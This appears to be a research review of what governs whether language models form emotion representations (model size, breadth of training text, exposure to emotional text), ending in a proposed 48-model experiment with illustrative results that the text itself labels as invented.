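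Approval is also only part of emotion. In a review of a horror film, "terrifying" can be praise, so a unit that tracks approval might give a positive reading for a frightened character in a story. Neither study examined fear, anger and grief separately or included a matched model trained on mixed text. Neither extracted a direction from one genre and tested it on fiction, conversation and news.

### How often a model must see a fact

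The exposure hypothesis implies that a model needs a minimum amount of relevant text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found something like a minimum for factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, but did not study emotions.

They asked whether a single linear map describes how a model gets from one half of a fact to the other. Let $s$ be the model's activation at "France" in a middle layer, and $o$ the final activation from which it predicts "Paris". If the relation is linear, the same matrix $W$ and vector $b$ work for every country:

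$$o\approx Ws+b$$

The researchers estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples per relation. They then used the map to edit activations, for example to make the model say Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. A relation's causality score is the share of these edits that worked, and they counted relations scoring above .9 as nearly perfectly linear.

Two of the three models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, have public training data in a known order. The researchers could therefore count how often the two halves of each fact had occurred together by the time developers saved a given copy of the model. Average causality passed .9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about this many times on average:

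| Model | Joint occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | 4,000 |

It made no difference when in training a relation reached this number of examples. Relations that reached it early already had good linear maps, even though the model was still poor at most things. Causality correlated at .82 with how often the two halves of a relation occurred together, but only at .66 with the frequency of the first half alone and .59 with that of the second. The smallest model needed the most examples, so capacity and exposure may partly substitute for each other, although three models are too few to establish this.

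A model can also answer correctly about a relation without representing it linearly. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average in OLMo 7B's training data. Given a few examples in the prompt, the model still named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the relation's causality score was 44%. If the same is true of emotions, a model trained on few examples of an emotion might handle it reasonably well without a clean vector for it.

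It is unclear how closely emotions resemble facts. An emotion vector is one direction, while these maps connect many pairs of terms. Merullo and colleagues left out non-factual relations because they are harder to count. Fear is even harder to count because a text can convey it without any fixed pair of words. The researchers also observed frequencies without changing them, so common relations might be linear for some reason other than their frequency.

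If a similar threshold held for emotions, large models would pass it easily. Suppose, with invented figures, that "afraid" occurs 30 times per million words, and that one in ten of those occurrences is near "dark". The two words would then appear together 4,000 times in about 1.3 billion words. An emotion word a hundred times rarer, with a companion word also near one in ten of its occurrences, would need about 130 billion. In models trained on trillions of tokens, researchers could therefore detect a threshold only by testing rare emotions.

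Apertus-8B, one of the two models studied by van der Ben and colleagues, has public training data, so researchers could run a first test of the exposure hypothesis without training a new model. They could count how often each of the 171 emotion words occurs in that data, then check whether the vectors for rare words are less consistent across different sets of stories.

### Adding and removing toxic text

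The most direct way to test whether models need exposure to emotional text to form emotion vectors would be to remove such text from a training corpus, train a model on the rest and look for the vectors. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. The closest substitutes involve toxic text, which overlaps with angry and contemptuous text but also includes insults written without much feeling.

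Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, began with a tiny transformer whose residual stream had four numbers. It had to learn twelve patterns, so the patterns had to share directions. The researchers measured how far pattern $i$ overlaps with others as

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a pattern's direction, scaled to length 1. If two directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the overlap is 0.6, so steering by one unit along the first also moves the reading on the second by 0.6. Patterns that were rare in training overlapped more with others, and the overlap fell as the researchers added examples of them. A model that has seen little jealousy might likewise have a jealousy vector that is hard to separate from its anger vector. With real emotions, though, some overlap is correct, because jealousy often involves anger.

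The researchers then trained versions of OLMo 1B on C4, a filtered set of web pages, and added between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum that they treat as almost entirely toxic. Probes on the model's attention heads identified toxic text about one percentage point more accurately on average with 25% 4chan than with none. Of the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic with the added text and about 6 without it. The models trained with 4chan wrote more toxic text by default but less when the researchers steered them away from toxicity, at least up to a certain share of 4chan.

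This is the closest thing to a controlled exposure experiment, but exposure wasn't the only thing that changed. Li and colleagues added 4chan text to a fixed amount of C4, which raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens and introduced a new genre. The probes improved only slightly, perhaps because C4 already contains some toxic text. The statistical test also seems to treat attention heads as independent observations, although they come from only a few trained models.

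*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) instead tested removing data, and found that filtering toxic text out of either C4 or the Pile, another large corpus, made a model worse at identifying toxicity. Light filtering had a tiny effect. Removing 0.9% of the Pile changed scores on four toxicity tests by between −0.9 and +0.1 points. Filtering for quality also made the model worse at identifying toxicity, so a filter can reduce exposure to something it wasn't meant to target.

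Training can also focus more on emotional words without changing the corpus. Some models learn by predicting hidden words. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026), a thesis, describes work by Sosea and colleagues, who hid words from emotion and sentiment lexicons more often than other words and found that this improved later emotion classification. This design holds the amount and breadth of text constant, so it separates the variables better than adding 4chan data does. But the improvement was measured after further training on labelled examples, so it doesn't show how the model represented emotion beforehand. The extra training on emotion words also may not help with text that expresses emotion without them.

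None of these studies tests a model with close to zero exposure to emotional text, and ordinary web corpora contain a lot of it. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) reports that most web text is neutral or happy, but a substantial minority is emotionally charged. Even if only 1% of a trillion-token corpus were strongly emotional, that would be 10 billion tokens.

### How early character traits appear in training

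Researchers can vary the amount of text without changing its breadth much by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Developers usually mix their corpus before training, so an early checkpoint was trained on much less text than the final model, but on a similar range of it.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B to find out when persona vectors form. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. The four traits studied were evil, sycophantic (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth), impolite and humorous. At each checkpoint, the researchers gave the model descriptions of a character called Alex, who had either the trait or its opposite, and let it continue the text. A second model discarded continuations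 that were incoherent or didn't show the intended trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of continuation.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining. The full pretraining run covered a little under 6 trillion tokens, so this share is 12 or 13 billion tokens, or very roughly 10 billion words. That is still more text than the review network's 7 billion words, so the finding doesn't show that a model can learn these traits from a small corpus.

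The vectors may have formed even earlier. The method works only once a model can write coherent text about the trait, which the first checkpoints couldn't do. Recording activations while the model processes existing stories, as most emotion studies do, would avoid this problem.

The early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining, although unrelated directions in such a large space would score close to 0. Much of the change in direction happened early in training. The early vectors could still steer the finished, instruction-tuned model.

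The traits also developed at different rates. The steering effect for evil levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that this is because evil is common online and simple to express, whereas humour requires more skill with language, but the study can't separate the effects of exposure and difficulty. In Apertus-8B, vectors also existed at the earliest available checkpoint, after 1.4% of training, and steering towards humour worked better than in OLMo-3.

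Character traits aren't emotions, since a cruel character can be calm. Both models are also fairly large, and if the pattern for facts holds here, a model with 1 billion parameters or fewer would need more text. Developers usually make training updates smaller towards the end of a run, which improves the final model, so an early checkpoint isn't equivalent to a model whose developers planned to stop there.

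### Encoding a feature and preferring it

Smaller amounts of text have clearer effects on grammar. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained versions of RoBERTa, a model that fills in hidden words, on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, with about the same proportions of Wikipedia and self-published books in each corpus. They also tested the public version, whose training text they estimate at 30 billion words.

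First, they checked whether each model encoded certain linguistic features, such as whether a sentence's main verb ends in "-ing". They trained each model further to classify sentences by one feature, then tested it on sentences with a different structure. Most models did almost perfectly on most features, even with little pretraining. Identifying adjectives and one type of sentence construction took about 100 million words of pretraining data.

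They then made the training examples ambiguous. For instance, every positive example had a main verb in "-ing" and also contained the word "the", while the negative examples had neither. A model could learn either rule, and test sentences with only one of the two features showed which rule it had learned. Models with up to 1 billion words of pretraining mostly followed surface features such as the presence of "the". Only the public version of RoBERTa showed a consistent preference for the grammatical feature, and even it often used the surface one.

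More pretraining also made the models easier to correct. The researchers replaced a small share of the ambiguous examples with ones in which only the grammatical rule worked. The 1-billion-word models began to switch to that rule when this share was between 0.1% and 0.3%, and the 10- and 100-million-word models when it was between 0.3% and 1%. The 1-million-word models never fully switched.

For emotion, the surface feature might be the word "afraid" and the deeper one a frightening situation. A model trained on little text might encode both but rely on the word whenever the two agree. It would then misread "I'm afraid we've run out of biscuits" as fearful. A probe trained only on text without emotion keywords could succeed even if the model usually relies on those keywords. Nobody seems to have run the ambiguous version of this test for emotion, though it would need only a few thousand labelled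 sentences.

Warstadt and colleagues expect that features requiring knowledge of meaning and of the world will take more data to learn than the grammatical ones they tested. They had to drop a task that involved spotting antonyms in a sentence, such as "little" and "big", because only the public version of RoBERTa could learn it. Recognizing emotion in text without emotion keywords is probably also one of these harder features, whereas models can learn the valence of single words from co-occurrence in a large corpus.

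The last step, from 1 billion words to the public version's 30 billion, also added news and other web pages, so the public version's preference for grammar could come partly from broader data. Model size varied too, because the researchers used smaller models for the smaller corpora to avoid overfitting. The findings up to 1 billion words are less affected by breadth, but they still don't separate the effect of the amount of data from that of model size.

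### Instruction tuning as more training data

Instruction tuning also trains a model on new text, mostly questions, requests and an assistant's replies. This dataset is much smaller than the pretraining data and narrower in tone. Comparing the base and tuned versions of a model shows whether such text can change emotion vectors that already exist.

In Gemma 2, tuning seems to have had a small effect on the valence and arousal correlations. Hollowell had predicted that it would raise both. Averaged over the three model sizes, the valence correlation rose by .056 and the arousal correlation fell by .083, both smaller changes than Hollowell's preset minimum of .15. However, each correlation changed in the same direction at every size, and resampling the rated emotions suggested that the changes were real.

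Tuning moved some emotions more than others. After aligning the first two components of each base model with those of its tuned version, Hollowell ranked the 171 emotions by how far each had moved. "Regretful" was in the top five at every model size, "guilty" in the top six and "remorseful" in the top thirteen. The rankings for the 2B and 27B models correlated at .81. In the 27B model, tuning also lowered the readings for these three emotions, "nostalgic" and "sympathetic" on neutral dialogues.

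One possible reason is that an assistant's replies contain a distinctive kind of apology and very little nostalgia. Hollowell didn't examine the tuning text, which Google has not released. A test of a related idea, that tuning moves self-conscious moral emotions the most, showed no effect, but it included only seven such emotions and could have missed a large effect.

The persona study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues also suggests that tuning mostly adjusts directions that already exist. Vectors from OLMo-3's early pretraining still steered the tuned model, but the evil and sycophancy vectors had less effect after a stage of tuning on preferences between pairs of answers.

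These results don't show that a model could learn emotion vectors from instruction data alone. The tuned models already had these vectors from training on a huge and varied corpus, and tuning on a little narrow text didn't destroy them. Tuning also changes what the model is trained to do, so even the small differences in Gemma 2 may not come from the text.

### Variety in the extraction stories

Unlike the training text, the stories used to extract emotion vectors don't change what a model has learned, but they do affect what researchers can find in it.

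Van der Ben and colleagues separated the effect of the model from the effect of the stories. They had Apertus-8B and Gemma 4 E4B each write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, then extracted vectors from both models with both sets of stories. The table shows the highest correlation with human ratings at any layer for each pairing of model and story set.

| Model | Valence, Apertus stories | Valence, Gemma stories | Arousal, Apertus stories | Arousal, Gemma stories |
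|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | .72 | .76 | .17 | .45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | .79 | .83 | .21 | .41 |

Averaged over the two models, switching from Apertus's stories to Gemma's raised the arousal correlation by .24 but the valence correlation by only .04. Averaged over the two story sets, both models had an arousal correlation of .31, so the difference in arousal came from the stories. Apertus-8B also had a higher arousal correlation with Gemma's stories than with its own, so the difference can't be explained by each model responding best to its own writing.

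Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in physical signs of arousal, but they haven't checked. With only nine stories per emotion, a few unusual ones could also have a large effect. A much larger set, such as Hollowell's, avoids that problem but still reflects the habits of its single author.

The form of the text can also matter. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted evil vectors from descriptions, dialogues and narration, then tested each vector on all three. Steering raised the evil score by 3.7 to 25.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and eight of the nine increases were statistically significant, all except that of the dialogue vector tested on narration. The vectors mostly worked across forms, but their effects were much larger when tested on dialogue, whichever form they came from.

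These effects can bias comparisons between training corpora. If a researcher trains one model on reviews and another on novels, then extracts emotion vectors from short stories, the model trained on novels has an advantage because the stories resemble its training text. The researcher would therefore also need to extract vectors from kinds of text that neither model saw in training.

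## Small-model experiments that would separate the hypotheses

Researchers who train models from scratch can independently set the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, the breadth of the text and its emotional content. They can also avoid distillation. The main obstacle is that very small models trained on ordinary text write little that makes sense, so it's hard to tell what they have learned.

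### What tiny models can do with simple stories

Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, got around this obstacle by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. To keep the stories from repeating, each prompt required a random noun, verb and adjective from a list of about 1,500 words, and some also asked for a feature such as dialogue or a bad ending. Despite the small vocabulary, the characters have plenty of feelings. In one story, thunder scares a girl called Lily, her mother hugs her, and then the roof falls on her decorations.

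Eldan and Li trained models with about 1 to 80 million parameters on these stories. GPT-4 graded the models' continuations of about 50 story openings from 0 to 10. The last column of the table describes a separate prompt, in which Lily dislikes swimming and her father wants to take her to the pool.

| Model, eight layers | Grammar | Consistency with the opening | What happens at the pool prompt |
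|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 6.14 | 4.45 | Lily hears that she can swim in the pool |
| 2.5M | 7.23 | 7.10 | Lily says yes, and they go |
| 8.3M | 7.72 | 8.02 | Lily says she doesn't want to go |
| 28M | 8.34 | 8.95 | Lily says no and wants to play at home |

GPT-2 Small, which is larger than all four, scored 5.40 for grammar and 4.32 for consistency. The test favours the tiny models because it uses the kind of story they were trained on, but it shows how much a small model can learn from simple text.

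On the pool prompt, the two larger models wrote continuations that fit Lily's feelings. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia 2.8B was the smallest model that could complete their stories about who enjoys parties. The pool prompt is a single example, and it is easier because only one character's attitude matters. Still, the result suggests that a model with 8 million parameters might link a character to a feeling if its training text is simple enough.

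Eldan and Li found that depth seemed to matter more than width for keeping track of a story, while width mattered more for facts. A one-layer model with 21 million parameters failed every prompt that tested tracking. They also report that consistency emerges when the width of the residual stream grows from 64 to 128. With twelve layers, the consistency score does jump at that step, from 4.75 to 7.20. With two layers, the same increase in width raises it from 2.41 to 4.75, and it reaches 7.20 only at a width of 256, so any threshold in width depends on depth.

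The usual tools for studying a model's internals also work at this size. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) applied circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders to TinyStories models with about 3 million parameters. Its circuit test used the grammatical task of identifying a sentence's indirect object. Nobody appears to have published emotion vectors from a model trained on TinyStories or a similar corpus.

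### Stories with labels, and text written by people

The closest published result comes from Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*. They considered TinyStories too formulaic, since 59% of its stories contain "once upon a time", so they had GPT-4o-mini write 2 million English stories with more variety. Each prompt specified a theme, topic, style and narrative feature, which the corpus keeps as labels. The themes include happiness, loss and betrayal, and the styles include melancholic and lighthearted.

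These labels could help separate an event from how it is told. If all pairings of the 63 themes and 23 styles were equally common, the corpus would contain about 1,400 stories for each pairing, such as lighthearted stories about loss. However, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified only 22.5% of themes and 14.5% of styles from the stories. Both figures are well above chance, but a researcher would need to check that stories labeled lighthearted actually are.

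Finke and colleagues trained models with 1.25 to 35 million parameters on stories and tested how well probes could recover general labels, such as theme, from their activations. The smallest model often reached only about half the accuracy of the best one. As a control, they randomized all the parameters of the 35M model, and probes still reached about 40% of the normal accuracy. Much of the smallest model's score may therefore come from the words in the stories rather than anything it learned. A randomized 1.25M model would be a fairer control for that score, because its residual stream is narrower than the 35M model's. The results also do not show how well probes recover emotions.

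The BabyLM challenge could supply text written by people. It invites researchers to train models as efficiently as possible on a fixed natural-language corpus. Finke and colleagues report that many entries have 10 to 100 million parameters. Researchers would need to check an entry's training data before using it to study emotion. For example, *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* (2023) added sentiment-classification data, built with lists of positive and negative words, to its training corpus, so a sentiment direction in that model could come from the added data.

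### A proposed design with 48 models

This proposed experiment, which nobody has run, would train models of four sizes on four corpora of 400 million tokens each. It would train each combination of size and corpus from three random starting points (seeds), for a total of 48 models.

| Corpus | Content | What differs from the simple stories |
|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | A random sample of TinyStories and SimpleStories | |
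| Filtered stories | The same pool of stories without emotional passages | Emotional content |
| Simple mixed text | Instructions, letters, news, conversations and stories in the same vocabulary | Breadth |
| Web text | Ordinary web pages | Breadth, vocabulary, emotional content and authorship |

Only the first two comparisons with the simple stories isolate one factor. The web text helps relate the results to ordinary language models, but it differs from the simple stories in too many ways to test either data hypothesis.

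TinyStories and SimpleStories together contain about 800 million words, so the filter could remove almost half of the text and still leave 400 million tokens. Cutting passages leaves stories that don't quite make sense, so the researchers should also cut random passages of the same length from the simple stories. The mixed text needs the same share of emotional passages as the simple stories, or it would change exposure to emotion as well as breadth. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* estimated the mix of emotions in 10 million web documents. The same kind of measurement, checked by human readers on a sample, would show whether the corpora have the intended emotional content.

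The sizes are about 1, 8, 33 and 125 million parameters. A transformer with $L$ layers, a residual stream $d$ numbers wide and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has roughly

$$N\approx 12Ld^2+Vd$$

parameters if it uses the same table to read and predict tokens. With eight layers and 8,192 tokens, widths of 64, 256, 544 and 1,088 give 0.9, 8.4, 32.9 and 122.6 million. Keeping the depth fixed means that size doesn't also change the number of layers. A few extra two-layer models could test depth separately.

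The second term matters most for the smallest model, where the embedding table makes up 57% of the parameters. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the table alone would have 3.2 million parameters, and the "1M" model would be more than three times its nominal size. Finke and colleagues point out that the sizes in model names in this literature differ in which parameters they include. By their count, TinyStories-33M has 68 million parameters in total.

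All 48 models should also share one tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. When Finke and colleagues switched from GPT-2's tokenizer to one designed for their stories, a model with the same architecture scored 26.7 points higher for coherence on a 100-point scale. If each corpus had its own tokenizer, such a gain could be mistaken for an effect of training data.

The experiments would require modest compute. Eldan and Li trained each of their models of up to about 35 million parameters in at most 30 hours on a single graphics processor. At that rate, training the 36 smaller models in the grid would take at most 45 days on one processor, or about a week on seven.

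### Test texts and measures

The tests need emotions that a young child knows, such as happy, excited, proud, calm, sad, scared, angry and lonely. For each emotion, writers would produce 36 short texts without emotion words, across six situations such as a storm, a lost toy or a new school. Each text would have a neutral version with nearly the same words. For example, "The thunder was loud. Mia pulled the blanket over her head" becomes "The rain was soft. Mia pulled the blanket over her bed." Human readers would check that each text conveys the intended emotion.

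The stories would cover several kinds of situation, following Keeman's *AIPsy-Affect*. That paper uses six because, with only a few, a feature that responds to one situation can look like an emotion feature. Researchers would fit each probe on some situations and test it on the others. A smaller set of stories would mismatch event and style, with a sad event told cheerfully and a happy one told gloomily.

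| Ability | Test |
|---|---|
| Valence axis | A direction fitted on happy, calm, sad and angry texts ranks proud above lonely and excited above scared |
| Affect detection | A probe scores the emotional text above its neutral version |
| Emotion categorisation | A probe chooses correctly between two emotions of similar valence, such as scared and angry |
| Arousal axis | A direction fitted on excited and calm texts ranks angry above lonely |
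| Character tracking | The fear score at "Tom" is higher after "The dog chased Tom while Anna slept" than after "The dog chased Anna while Tom slept" |
| Causal use | Removing the fear direction weakens the preference for "hid" over "stayed" more than removing random directions does |

The first five tests are choices between two options, so guessing gets 50% in each. This makes the scores easier to compare, though some choices will still be harder than others. The valence test replaces the usual correlation with human ratings because eight emotions are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. With that many, a correlation of .70 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to .94.

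The causal test uses actions rather than emotion words because a model trained on the filtered stories may never have learned "scared". For character tracking, *Modeling Naive Psychology of Characters in Simple Commonsense Stories* (2018) provides stories in which people labeled each character's emotional reactions, though some of the stories would need simpler words.

Each score should be compared with scores from word counts, the model's own embedding table and an untrained network of the same shape, all on the same texts. Static word vectors would be a useful fourth baseline. Barenholtz used them to classify twelve emotions in stories written to avoid naming the emotions, and the right stories ranked above the others 84% to 88% of the time, even on new topics. Those vectors were trained on much more than 400 million tokens, so a tiny model should be compared with vectors trained on the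 same text as the model.

### The pattern that each hypothesis predicts

To test diversity, the researchers must use texts from a genre that no model has seen in training. Short plays in simple words would work if the researchers removed plays from all four corpora. The table shows the expected results for one ability on these texts if only one factor matters.

| Hypothesis | Pattern across the 16 combinations |
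|---|---|
| Capacity, with a threshold of, say, 20M | The 1M and 8M models fail on every corpus, and the 33M and 125M models can succeed |
| Diversity | Models trained on simple mixed text or web text succeed, and models trained on either set of stories fail |
| Exposure | Models trained on filtered stories fail, and the others succeed if the web text contains enough emotion |
| Minimal requirements | Every model that predicts its own kind of text well succeeds, even with filtered stories |
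| Staged requirements | The pattern differs between abilities, in an order that the researchers stated in advance |

Scale and training data probably both matter. A grid of model sizes and datasets can show whether the effect of the data depends on model size. For example, small models might need simple text to form emotion-like representations, while large models can form them from any text.

### Reading an invented set of results

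Suppose the researchers test emotion categorisation on the plays. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, averaged over three seeds. The best baseline gets 61%. All figures are invented.

| Parameters | Simple stories | Filtered stories | Simple mixed text | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 64 | 60 | 63 | 58 |
| 8M | 78 | 65 | 79 | 63 |
| 33M | 84 | 70 | 86 | 72 |
| 125M | 85 | 73 | 88 | 80 |
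| Average | 78 | 67 | 79 | 68 |

If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, two cells need to differ by about 5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The averages at the bottom each cover twelve models, so a difference of about 2.5 points between them is enough. Being able to detect smaller differences is the main advantage of running the whole grid instead of a few separate comparisons.

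At 1M, no score is clearly above the baseline. These models may be too small for the task, or they may need different training.

At 8 million parameters, the models trained on simple stories and simple mixed text score 17 and 18 points above the baseline, so emotion categorisation, as tested here, does not need a larger model. A researcher who had trained only on web text would have seen a score of 63% and might have concluded that the model was too small.

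At 33M, all four scores are above the baseline. Comparing the columns shows that the apparent threshold depends on the training text. The web column alone would suggest that the ability emerges between 8M and 33M.

At 125M parameters, the models trained on simple stories have barely improved, while those trained on web text have gained another 8 points. Extra parameters seem to help most when the training text is complicated.

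In the column averages, simple mixed text scores only about one point higher than simple stories, so breadth has no clear effect. Removing emotional passages lowers the average by about 11 points, which supports the exposure hypothesis. But the larger models trained on filtered stories still beat the baseline. Either they learned from emotional text that the filter missed, or they need less of it than that hypothesis suggests. The researchers could find out which by filtering more strictly and checking whether the scores fall further.

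### Unfamiliar words and undertrained models

A tiny model may fail a test because it doesn't know the words. For example, the *AIPsy-Affect* vignette about the emptied college fund mentions a withdrawal form and a reporting threshold. A model trained on children's stories has probably never seen these phrases, so a low score wouldn't be evidence that it lacks a representation of anger. Every important word in the test texts should occur at least a few hundred times in each corpus. This is hardest to achieve in the filtered stories, where the filter may have removed most mentions of storms and fierce dogs along with the fear. Some of these words will survive in neutral passages, such as "hid" in a game of hide-and-seek, and the researchers could add neutral sentences containing the rest.

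Large models may also do badly because they have had too little training. In one pass through a corpus of 400 million tokens, the smallest model gets over 400 tokens per parameter, while the largest gets about three. Eldan and Li trained all their models for the same number of steps, and prediction error for the eight-layer models fell from 2.08 at a width of 64 to 1.18 at 768, then rose slightly to 1.20 at 1,024. If emotion scores levelled off in the same way, size would seem to have stopped mattering, even though the largest models might only need more training.

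Researchers could train each model on its corpus for several passes and stop when error on unseen text no longer falls. They should also save checkpoints and compare models of different sizes at the same error. If an 8M and a 125M model trained on the same corpus have equal emotion scores whenever their errors are equal, size affects the scores only by helping the model predict text. This comparison doesn't work between corpora, because simple stories are easier to predict than web pages.

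### What synthetic text passes on

A model trained on TinyStories learns from text that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. If those models have a well-organised representation of emotion, their stories will reflect it, with frightened characters behaving in typical ways and similar feelings appearing in similar scenes. Emotion may then be easier for the small model to learn than it would be from human writing. This resembles distillation, except that the small model trains only on the larger models' text, not their output probabilities. No published experiment seems to have measured the size of this effect for emotion, so it is only a plausible concern.

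The stories do repeat stock phrases. In SimpleStories, 7.5% of stories contain "took a deep breath", 3.7% contain "felt a spark of", 3.5% contain "felt a rush of" and 3.1% contain "felt the weight of". A model trained on them gets many examples in which the name of a feeling follows a fixed phrase. Finke and colleagues also found no violent stories, which they attribute to the safety training of the model that generated the corpus. The corpus may therefore contain less terror and rage than human fiction.

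If a model with 8 million parameters has the representation, that rules out a higher capacity threshold, even if the model inherited the structure from its synthetic training data. Inheritance does weaken conclusions about data, because 400 million tokens of synthetic stories might be enough when the same amount of human writing is not. Training a few extra models on human-written text, such as the BabyLM corpus, would test this directly.

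The test texts can have the same problem, which Hollowell warns about in stories written by Claude. If GPT-4o-mini wrote both the training stories and the tests, a small model could succeed by recognising GPT-4o-mini's writing style. Humans should therefore write most of the test texts, and an unrelated language model should write a second set so that researchers can check whether the results depend on the writer.

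### Which layer to read

An experiment that reads only one layer, chosen in advance, can miss a representation. In SmolLM2 1.7B, which has 24 layers, Jeong found that the average cosine similarity between emotion vectors was .960 at layer 6, .357 at layer 12 and .930 at layer 24. A researcher who read only layer 6 or layer 24 would have concluded that the model hardly distinguishes emotions. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) reports that unpleasant valence depends mainly on early layers and pleasant valence on middle to late ones, so a single layer might also capture fear well but joy badly.

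Choosing the layer with the highest test score gives an inflated result, because the scores at the eight layers are noisy. Khan and colleagues avoided this by choosing layers with a separate set of emotional texts, without looking at the sentiment results they wanted to explain. The proposed experiment could choose layers this way for every model and publish the scores at all eight. Untrained networks should go through the same selection, since otherwise only the trained models would benefit from it.

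### What a failed test means

A probe may find nothing because the model lacks the representation, but also because the model encodes the information nonlinearly, the test is too hard, or there are too few texts to detect a small effect.

If a probe fails to detect emotion, a positive control can help show why. Researchers could use the same kind of probe and the same number of texts to detect something the model must know, such as whether a story is about an animal or a child. If this probe also fails, the method is at fault. If it succeeds, the failure to detect emotion is stronger evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

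The researchers should also decide in advance the smallest effect that would matter. Suppose they choose 5 points above the baseline. A result of 1 point with a 95% interval from −2 to 4 is then reasonable evidence that the model lacks the ability, at least in the form they tested. A result of 4 points with an interval from −4 to 12 is also not statistically significant, but it leaves the question open because the interval includes effects larger than 5 points.

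### Why one success counts for more than one failure

With a threshold of 100 million parameters, the capacity hypothesis is that no smaller model can form emotion-like representations. Finding one in a single 8M model would refute it. Failing to find one would not confirm it, because a different corpus, training run or test might have succeeded.

As an illustration with invented probabilities, suppose a researcher thinks the 100M threshold is as likely to be real as not. If it is real, an 8M model has a 5% chance of passing the test because of some flaw in it. If it isn't, the model has only a 60% chance of passing, because the corpus or the training might be unsuitable.

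| Result | Chance if the threshold is real | Chance if it isn't | Probability of the threshold afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model passes | 5% | 60% | 8% |
| The model fails | 95% | 40% | 70% |

A pass lowers the researcher's credence from 50% to 8%, while a failure raises it only to 70%. Repeating the failed run with new seeds would add little, because any flaw in the corpus or the test would affect the new runs too. Failures on several corpora, with successful positive controls, would be stronger evidence.

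The argument depends on the 5% figure. If a model could pass by counting words, passes would be common even if the threshold were real, and one success would be little evidence against it. The counterexample therefore has to beat the baselines, replicate across seeds and work in an unfamiliar genre.

A success would also refute only the specific claim being tested. An 8M model that detects affect may still be unable to track which character is afraid. Larger models might still detect affect better, and models trained on web text might still need more parameters to detect it. Earlier studies found usable sentiment directions in models with around 100 million parameters. This grid would extend the search to models about a hundred times smaller.
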